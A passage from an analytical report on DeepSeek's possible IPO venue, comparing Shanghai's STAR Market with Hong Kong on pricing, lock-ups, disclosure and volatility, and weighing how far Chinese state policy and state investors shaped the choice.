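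Hong Kong has somewhat more room for an IPO of this size. 东方财富网's *前11个月香港新上市公司共130家、募资4102.86亿港元* (2026) reports that new listings there raised HK$410.3 billion in the first 11 months of 2026. DeepSeek's 68.4 billion yuan, or about HK$80 billion, would have been 19% of that total, compared with 30% of the mainland's. Foreign investors supplied little of the demand for CXMT's shares in Shanghai. In early December, investors using the trading link with Hong Kong held about 101 million CXMT shares, equal to 1.3% of the number sold in the IPO.

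The IPO market had cooled by the end of the year. Only five companies listed on the mainland in November, raising 3.0 billion yuan, the lowest monthly figure since March 2025, according to 王 (2026) in *IPO月报｜11月A股首发上会数略有回升*. Eight applicants withdrew that month, including a loss-making medical company that had applied to the STAR Market less than five months earlier. 东方财富网's *11月IPO“控速* (2026) describes the slowdown as "speed control". Hong Kong received one new application in November, its lowest monthly number in years.

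### Selling too cheaply

A large first-day gain means the company could have charged more for its shares. CXMT received 57.9 billion yuan for shares that were worth about 328 billion by the evening of 27 July. The difference went to the funds and lottery winners who had bought at the IPO price.

Such gains are common on the mainland. The average first-day rise in 2026 was 279% by the time Unitree listed, according to Dao Insights' *Unitree shares soar 460% on Shanghai debut*. One cause is that underwriters have to discard the highest bids from institutional investors when they set the price. DeepSeek would probably have avoided much of this cost in Hong Kong, where Z.ai's shares rose 13% on their first day and MiniMax's rose 109%.

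DeepSeek has benefited from buying shares at low IPO prices. Its funds put about 316 million yuan into the CXMT and Unitree offerings. If they still held all the shares in early December, their holdings were worth about 1.5 billion yuan.

### The listings that failed

**Ant Group**, which owns the payment app Alipay, came within two days of the world's largest IPO. It planned to raise about $34.5 billion, split between the STAR Market and Hong Kong, with trading to start on 5 November 2020. The SSE's committee had approved the listing in less than four weeks, the CSRC had registered the offering, and investors had applied for shares through more than 5 million mainland accounts.

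On 24 October Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. On 2 November the regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives and published draft rules for online lending. The SSE suspended the listing the next day, saying the meeting and the change in regulation might mean Ant no longer met the listing conditions.

The draft rules would have made the business described in Ant's prospectus much less profitable. Ant's most profitable business was arranging loans for banks, and it supplied only about 2% of the money itself. Under the draft, an online lender would have to provide at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank.

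The CSRC's current registration rules still let the authorities stop an offering between registration and trading if something important changes. Listing in Hong Kong would not have protected DeepSeek from this risk, since Ant halted the Hong Kong half of its IPO on the same day the Shanghai half was suspended.

Yitu, a Shanghai company best known for facial recognition, applied to the STAR Market in November 2020 and hoped to raise about 7.5 billion yuan. It had lost more than 7 billion yuan in three and a half years. Much of that loss was an accounting effect. Investors in Yitu's offshore parent held preferred shares that Yitu accounted for as debt, so it recorded a loss whenever its value rose.

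In March 2021, Yitu asked the SSE to pause its review, and it withdrew its application in the middle of the year. It gave no full public explanation. Its offshore parent, special voting shares and large losses gave the reviewers more to question while the authorities were becoming stricter with applicants.

Megvii, a Beijing competitor, first applied to list in Hong Kong in August 2019, but the US government added the company to the Entity List that October and the application lapsed. The SSE accepted its STAR Market application in March 2021, and the listing committee approved it that September. The CSRC then asked further questions and never registered the offering, and Megvii withdrew its application in November 2024.

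The CSRC's 20-working-day limit did not help Megvii, because it excludes the time a company spends answering questions and updating its accounts. Megvii also had an offshore parent and losses inflated by preferred shares. While China was introducing stricter privacy laws, the company had to explain where it got the face images used to train its software. The CSRC never said publicly which of these problems was decisive. SenseTime, a third facial recognition company, applied in Hong Kong in August 2021 and was trading there by the end of December, so Hong Kong was open to such companies while Megvii waited in Shanghai.

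CloudWalk, based in Guangzhou, was in the same business as Yitu and Megvii and, like them, was losing money and on the Entity List. It still listed on the STAR Market on 27 May 2022, about 18 months after the SSE accepted its application. The main difference was that CloudWalk was a mainland company that had raised money mostly in yuan, so it did not have to explain an offshore parent.

Like CloudWalk's, DeepSeek's models raise questions about training data, but they are less sensitive than facial recognition. CloudWalk raised only 1.73 billion yuan of the 3.75 billion it had hoped for, because investors in early 2022 had little interest in loss-making technology companies.

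### How long would shareholders have to wait?

The STAR Market locks in founders and researchers for longer than Hong Kong does. Liang would have to wait 36 months after listing under rule 2.4.4 of the listing rules, or three full financial years under rule 2.4.3 if DeepSeek stayed unprofitable. Two rules also restrict researchers:

- Rule 2.4.3 makes directors, senior managers and core technical staff wait the same three full financial years as the controller, even if they resign, unless the company makes a profit sooner.
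- Rule 2.4.5 covers core technical staff at any company. They must wait 12 months after listing and six months after leaving, and for four years after their lock-up ends they may sell only a quarter of their original holding each year. Unused amounts carry over.

The three-year wait counts only full financial years, so it can last more than three years from listing. If DeepSeek listed in August 2027 and stayed unprofitable, the three years would be 2028, 2029 and 2030, and a core researcher could not sell before January 2031. If DeepSeek made a profit for 2028, the researcher could start selling the day after the company published its 2028 annual report, in spring 2029, but Liang would still have to wait until August 2030.

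CSRC guidance also requires employees who receive options before the IPO and exercise them after it to keep the shares for three years. Someone who exercised an option in September 2027 would have to pay for the shares then but could not sell them until September 2030. After a Shanghai listing, DeepSeek's researchers would therefore know what their options were worth long before they could turn them into cash. This delay weakens the case for Shanghai as a way to keep staff, although it also discourages people from leaving early.

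They would have avoided most of this in Hong Kong. Mainland company law would still have barred them from selling pre-IPO shares for a year and limited directors and senior managers to selling a quarter of their holdings each year. Hong Kong's own rules generally keep a controlling shareholder from selling for six months and from giving up control for another six. Founders of Chapter 18C companies have to wait one or two years to sell, depending on the company's revenue.

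#### The October 2026 investors

The CSRC's 2021 guidance requires investors who buy shares within a year before the application to hold them for 36 months from the purchase. The company register recorded the October investors' shares on 17 November 2026, so the rule covers them if DeepSeek applies before mid-November 2027. The table assumes that DeepSeek applies in March 2027 and lists that August.

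| Restriction | Earliest sale |
|---|---|
| One year after listing, for all pre-IPO shares | August 2028 |
| 36 months after a late purchase | November 2029 |
| 36 months after listing, if the SSE treats the shares as controlled by Liang | August 2030 |
| Three full financial years, if Liang controls the shares and DeepSeek remains unprofitable | January 2031 |

The state AI fund holds its shares directly and votes them itself. It could sell its October shares in November 2029. The private investors would probably have to wait until at least August 2030, because Liang manages their partnership. The June investors are also under a private five-year lock-up until 2031.

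Even then, they could not all sell at once. A controller and anyone acting with it may generally sell, in total, no more than 1% of the company through ordinary trading in any 90 days, plus 2% in large private trades. After a 10% IPO, the two investor partnerships would own about 21.9% of DeepSeek. If Liang sold nothing and they sold 3% every 90 days, they would need about 21 months to sell out. Selling blocks of shares to institutions, which the STAR Market allows under a separate procedure, could shorten this.

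In Hong Kong, the October investors would have faced only the one-year wait, unless their contracts with Liang set different terms. The CSRC would also have had to process the conversion of their shares into tradable ones.

### Selling more shares later

Under the CSRC's 2023 rules, the SSE has two months to review a Shanghai-listed company's application to sell new shares, and the CSRC has 15 working days to register it, not counting time spent answering questions. In a private placement, the company may sell to at most 35 investors, at no less than 80% of the recent average share price, and most buyers must hold the shares for six months.

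Companies can raise small amounts through a faster procedure. Shareholders can authorize the board in advance to raise up to 300 million yuan, or 20% of net assets if that is less, and the SSE then decides within days. For DeepSeek, 300 million yuan would have covered less than six days of infrastructure spending at its early 2026 pace.

DeepSeek would have avoided most of this delay in Hong Kong, where Z.ai completed a share placement overnight in July. But Shanghai's slower process gives existing shareholders some protection against a company issuing shares too freely.

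### What DeepSeek would have to publish

DeepSeek, which has never published accounts, would have to publish three years of them. The CSRC's format standard for prospectuses would also require it to explain where its core technology came from and how it plans to use the money it raises.

Information about customers and suppliers is more sensitive. The prospectus must give the combined share of sales made to the top five customers and of purchases made from the top five suppliers. It must also name any customer or supplier that accounts for more than half of the total, is new to the top five, or is one of a few on which the company depends heavily. DeepSeek's infrastructure spending grew so steeply in 2026 that its main chip and server suppliers have almost certainly changed. It would have to name the new ones or persuade the SSE to grant an exemption. Chinese chip designers have often obtained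 exemptions and used a code letter instead of a supplier's name.

The SSE also publishes its questions and the company's answers, including those from any pre-review. These can run to hundreds of pages, and readers could learn from them how DeepSeek paid High-Flyer for computers or why it thought the departure of senior researchers had done no lasting harm.

After listing, DeepSeek would have to report every quarter, so anyone could calculate its gross margin after it cut a price or bought more expensive chips. 腾讯科技 did this for Moore Threads, using the company's published results to calculate that its gross margin fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the second.

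These reports can also show that a headline profit is flattering. MetaX announced a profit of 612 million yuan for the first half of 2026, but 第一财经 found in the accounts that 887 million had come from gains in the value of MetaX's investments, while its operations had used almost 1.3 billion yuan in cash. DeepSeek also owns shares in other companies, so investors would have to check its profits in the same way.

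A Hong Kong listing would have spared DeepSeek only part of this disclosure. Hong Kong also requires audited accounts and a detailed prospectus, and Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish their losses there. But the Hong Kong exchange keeps its questions to applicants private, requires results only twice a year and usually lets companies describe their main customers and suppliers without naming them.

### Swings in the share price

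Small investors are very interested in new technology shares. Dao Insights reports that nearly 9.8 million individual accounts applied for Unitree's. Unitree opened at 1,100 yuan, closed its first day at 845 and fell below 550 on its 11th trading day, according to 东方财富网's *市值蒸发超2000亿元！上市第11个交易日 宇树科技股价腰斩* (2026). The price later doubled from its low, then dropped about 8% on the morning of 1 December, after China announced export controls on some legged robots.

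Institutions are also a cause. On 7 September a nine-month lock-up ended for those that had bought Moore Threads shares in its IPO. The released shares made up only 5.48% of the company but increased the number available for trading by 85%. The price fell by 20%, the most the STAR Market allows in a day. The institutions had paid 114.28 yuan a share, and the price was still above 400. A venture investor told 腾讯科技 that the institutions would sell whatever they could.

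A much larger lock-up, covering 39.55% of Moore Threads, was due to end on 7 December. 第一财经's *12月解禁4771亿元* (2026) calculates that lock-ups ending that month would free mainland shares worth 477 billion yuan for sale. DeepSeek could face similar selling pressure around 2030. If only the 10% sold in the IPO were trading until then, the release of the investor partnerships' shares would more than triple the number available to trade.

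CXMT's record suggests that good results do not prevent large falls in share price. Its shares traded at 59.05 yuan on 27 August and closed at 38.80 on 3 November, which 东方财富网 reported as their lowest close since listing. In between, it had earned 54.4 billion yuan in a single quarter. CXMT was preparing in November to spend several billion yuan buying back its shares, less than four months after raising 66.6 billion yuan from the public.

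A falling share price would make DeepSeek's options less attractive to researchers and its next share sale more expensive for the company. Listing in Hong Kong would not have protected it from this, as the steep falls in Z.ai's and MiniMax's shares showed. MiniMax's shares dropped when its lock-up ended in July. Z.ai's rose 13% on the day its lock-up ended, which 腾讯科技 attributes partly to promises by its main IPO investors to keep their shares. Hong Kong has no daily limit on price changes, so shares can fall further in a day there than in Shanghai.

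## How far did the Chinese state shape the choice?

No known report says that Chinese officials told DeepSeek to list in Shanghai. Liang may have chosen the market freely because it suited a mainland company with yuan investors. Or the state may have left him little choice, either because officials privately told him what they wanted or because they used rules and funding to make Shanghai the easy option.

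### The order of events

| Date | Government policy | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping invite Liang to meetings | R1 makes the company famous |
| 18 June 2025 | The CSRC extends the fifth listing standard to AI, commercial space and low-altitude aviation | No outside investors |
| 13 March 2026 | The new five-year plan backs large models | No funding round yet |
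| April 2026 | Regulators reportedly tell some AI companies to refuse American money, and the government blocks Meta's purchase of Manus | Opens its first round |
| 15–16 June 2026 | | First round closes |
| 17 June 2026 | Wu Qing announces support for listings by model developers, and the SSE publishes Guideline No. 10 | |
| Mid-July 2026 | | Bloomberg reports the plan for a mainland IPO |

DeepSeek was already a national success when the CSRC first opened the fifth standard to AI companies, and its example probably helped persuade officials that such companies were worth supporting. But the reform also covered rockets and drones, and the CSRC is very unlikely to have acted at DeepSeek's request, because High-Flyer was still funding DeepSeek and it did not want outside investors.

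The five-year plan is weaker evidence, because the passage that the Shanghai Stock Exchange quotes in its drafting notes is industrial policy for a whole sector and does not mention where companies should list.

### Was Guideline No. 10 written for DeepSeek?

Wu announced the guideline at the annual Lujiazui Forum, where he had announced the previous year's reforms on almost the same date. That schedule is a simpler explanation than coordination for why the guideline came out a day or two after DeepSeek's first round closed. The round closed when DeepSeek's investors had finished negotiating, about two months after it opened.

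The SSE's 15-article rule also must have taken time to write. According to its drafting notes, the SSE studied the development of model companies, asked for opinions and drew on its experience of reviewing applications, all under the CSRC's guidance. The notes don't name any company, but they also don't date the consultation or list its participants, so DeepSeek may have been consulted.

A Shanghai policy document suggests that officials had expected the guideline for some time. On 30 June, nine Shanghai authorities (2026), including the CSRC's local office, issued *上海市充分发挥直接融资功能 进一步加强科技金融服务的若干措施*, a list of measures for financing technology companies. It still calls for the SSE to issue guidance on how AI companies can use the fifth standard, although the SSE had issued it 13 days earlier. The authorities had presumably drafted that passage before 17 June and not updated it.

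Some parts of the guideline fit DeepSeek less well than they seem to. The SSE treats investment by experienced professional investors as an important sign of a company's standing, and DeepSeek had just taken on its first such investors. But the SSE had already introduced this test for the fifth standard in 2025. The guideline also requires definite plans to make money, which was one of DeepSeek's weaker points.

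A better argument for a connection is that few of the best-known developers needed the new rule. Z.ai already had enough revenue for the fourth standard, and MiniMax came under separate rules for companies listed abroad. Based on DeepSeek's 2025 accounts, the fifth standard was its only ordinary route to a listing. Anyone drafting the guideline in early 2026 would have known that it could help the country's most famous AI company, but also that it could help less famous ones with little revenue.

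Regulators therefore probably had companies like DeepSeek in mind, which is normal when they write rules for a small industry. It would take much more evidence to conclude that they wrote the rule at DeepSeek's request, or that DeepSeek, which may not need the rule, had promised to use it.

The government's interest is easier to establish. Global Times reported that Wu said the CSRC would "actively support high-quality AI large model companies in going public". The paper also quoted Tian Yun, a Beijing economist, as saying the change would direct private savings into advanced technology and help China lead the global AI competition. A DeepSeek listing would be the most visible success the policy could have.

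### The state AI fund

The National AI Industry Investment Fund, set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, put about 1 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's funding rounds. In the first round, it was reportedly the only outside investor with voting rights and no lock-up.

The fund's votes are too few to matter, but its direct stake gives it better access to information. Any shareholder in an ordinary limited company can ask to inspect the account books. Investors in Liang's partnerships have no such legal right because they are not shareholders of DeepSeek. The fund's advantage will shrink when DeepSeek converts into a joint-stock company, because a shareholder will then need to have held 3% of the shares for at least 180 days to inspect the books. Putting a proposal to a shareholders' meeting will require 1%.

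A small state holding can carry a lot of influence if the company's articles of association give it special rights. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Chinese officials call such holdings special management shares, and foreign commentators usually call them golden shares. No report says the AI fund has a board seat or a veto at DeepSeek, but the articles DeepSeek filed in November could grant either.

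DeepSeek may have made an exception for the fund simply because the fund's rules, like those of the state investor that stayed out of the October round, forbid investing through a structure like Liang's. In that case, DeepSeek had to let the fund invest directly or do without it.

The fund's exemption from the lock-up may also matter little. 智东西, citing The Information, reports that the other investors agreed to hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. If so, an IPO in 2027 would end the private lock-up for everyone, and the official restrictions on selling would then apply. The exemption would have helped the fund only while DeepSeek was private, when there were few ways to sell anyway.

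### Other state investors

The October round brought in much more state money. The company register lists each investor's share of Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership Liang set up for the round, but not what each paid. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for its 9.57% share, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion yuan. Multiplying that total by each of the other investors' shares gives their contributions.

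| Investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate investment |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 billion yuan |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 billion yuan |
| A fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 billion yuan |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 billion yuan |
| Two vehicles linked to CICC, a state-backed investment bank | 1.91% | 2.0 billion yuan |
| A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 billion yuan |
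| National AI Industry Investment Fund | None, as it invested directly | 1.0 billion yuan |

These investments total 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round, which matches the state share that The Information reported. Register data in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* confirm that only Tencent and CATL contributed more than China Mobile and CITIC Securities. In September, 金融界 also named the city of Hefei's state investors as newcomers. They are not among the 31 partners, although they could have invested through another investor's fund.

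Together, the state investors in the table own about 5% of DeepSeek. They hold nearly all of it through Liang's partnership, where they have no votes, which would be odd if the government wanted to run the company through its shares. Still, 杨 reports that many backers, including private ones, said they invested partly to support Chinese models.

Most of the state money also came too late to explain the choice of Shanghai. DeepSeek was already preparing a mainland IPO in mid-July, when the second round was just beginning. The AI fund had invested by then, but its 1 billion yuan was 2% of the first round, and DeepSeek could easily have replaced it. The later investors may have made the plan harder to change. China Life and China Mobile, both formerly listed in New York, have no obvious reason to push DeepSeek toward foreign shareholders.

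The state has stronger means of influence over DeepSeek than owning shares. The company needs the authorities' permission to offer new chatbots, and it will need land and power for its data center in Inner Mongolia. Its founder could plausibly choose the venue that officials prefer without waiting for an instruction. But the same incentive would apply to almost any large Chinese technology company, including those that listed in Hong Kong.

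### Limits on foreign money

Chinese policy toward foreign investment in AI became much stricter while DeepSeek was looking for its first investors. On 24 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, and other regulators had told several technology companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it. The companies included Moonshot and StepFun, another Chinese model developer, according to Sultan and Lamba's Reuters summary of the report. Regulators had also decided to restrict sales of existing ByteDance shares to American investors.

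The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* notes that Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and that no Chinese official confirmed the policy. The summaries of Bloomberg's report do not name DeepSeek. The guidance may have covered DeepSeek too, but the company had no American investors to turn away.

Three days later the government acted in public. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. The authorities reportedly stopped Manus executives from leaving China during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid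 intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the purchase in a single sentence and ordered the parties to undo it.

The NDRC prohibited Meta's takeover of Manus under foreign investment rules that had been in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, believes this was the first publicly reported use of the rules to prohibit a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company. As the law firm O'Melveny points out, the order covered the Manus "project" and did not name a company, so moving the legal headquarters abroad had not put the business out of the NDRC's reach.

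The Manus decision made any plan to move DeepSeek's ownership offshore look dangerous, which strengthened the case against New York. It was a much weaker reason to avoid Hong Kong, because Meta wanted to own all of Manus and its technology, whereas investors in a Hong Kong IPO would have bought a small minority of DeepSeek's shares and left Liang in control. DeepSeek could also have listed there as a mainland company. Under the 2021 rules, the CSRC and the review office decide how the rules apply when foreigners buy Chinese companies' shares on an exchange.

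Shopifreaks' *China is restricting top AI firms including Moonshot, StepFun, and ByteDance* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of the April news, adds that Beijing was moving to restrict IPOs by Chinese companies with offshore parents. The newsletter is a weak source, but Moonshot decided the following month to move its parent company onshore, which is consistent with the claim. DeepSeek had no offshore parent, so such a restriction would not have pushed it toward either market.

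No dollar funds are known to have joined either of DeepSeek's rounds. The October register lists only mainland companies and partnerships. Some belong to investment firms such as IDG and Boyu, which also manage dollars for foreign clients but took part through mainland vehicles. Foreign investors have an indirect interest through Tencent, whose largest shareholder is Prosus, an investment company listed in Amsterdam. Some may also have bought some of the resold stakes that DeepSeek was trying to trace.

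Dollar funds usually want to sell their shares for a currency they can take home, so with enough of them among its shareholders, DeepSeek would have been under pressure to choose Hong Kong. If it had none because of the guidance on American money, the government influenced the venue before Liang had considered one. But DeepSeek was offered more yuan than it would accept, so Liang might have done without foreign funds anyway.

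### What Moonshot's filing shows

Moonshot's confidential filing in Hong Kong in September is the best evidence that the government had not told all leading AI developers to list at home. Moonshot had reportedly received the guidance on American money, so officials were already paying attention to its foreign investors. The company is very unlikely to have spent months preparing an application it knew the government had forbidden.

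Z.ai and MiniMax are weaker examples because they listed in Hong Kong in January, before the government tightened its policy. Z.ai's share sale in July is better evidence, since it came more than two months after the Manus decision and the authorities did not stop it.

In their measures of 30 June, the Shanghai authorities called for more model developers to list on the STAR Market and proposed shorter waits between share sales, which would remove one of Shanghai's disadvantages. But they also promised to help companies with overseas listings and to attract foreign capital, so even they did not treat the choice between the two markets as a test of loyalty. The city government has no authority over a company in Hangzhou, but it would be unlikely to promise help with something Beijing had banned.

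However, Moonshot has only applied, and the CSRC could still delay its listing. Officials may also feel more strongly about DeepSeek, which is better known abroad and worth more. Moonshot's application is therefore evidence against a general order, but officials may still have spoken privately with Liang.

### What would settle the question?

The most useful evidence would be about DeepSeek's plans before mid-July 2026. If Liang had hired advisers for a Hong Kong IPO and suddenly dropped them after meeting officials, that would point strongly to pressure. If he had compared the two markets and rejected Hong Kong because of its costs or investors, the choice would look like an ordinary business decision. The prospectus is unlikely to describe such discussions, but bankers and lawyers who took part may eventually do so.

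Moonshot's application offers an earlier test of whether Hong Kong was open to DeepSeek. If the CSRC clears it in the usual time, Hong Kong probably was. A long unexplained delay, or a sudden switch to Shanghai, would suggest that the government wants its leading model developers to list in mainland China first.

Special treatment for DeepSeek in Shanghai would be harder to interpret. A review as fast as SMIC's in 2020 would show that the authorities were eager for DeepSeek to list there, but not that they had forced it to. Special rights for the AI fund would be more revealing, and the prospectus would have to disclose them. For example, a veto agreed in June over where DeepSeek could list would mean the state had a formal say in the venue before the plan became public.
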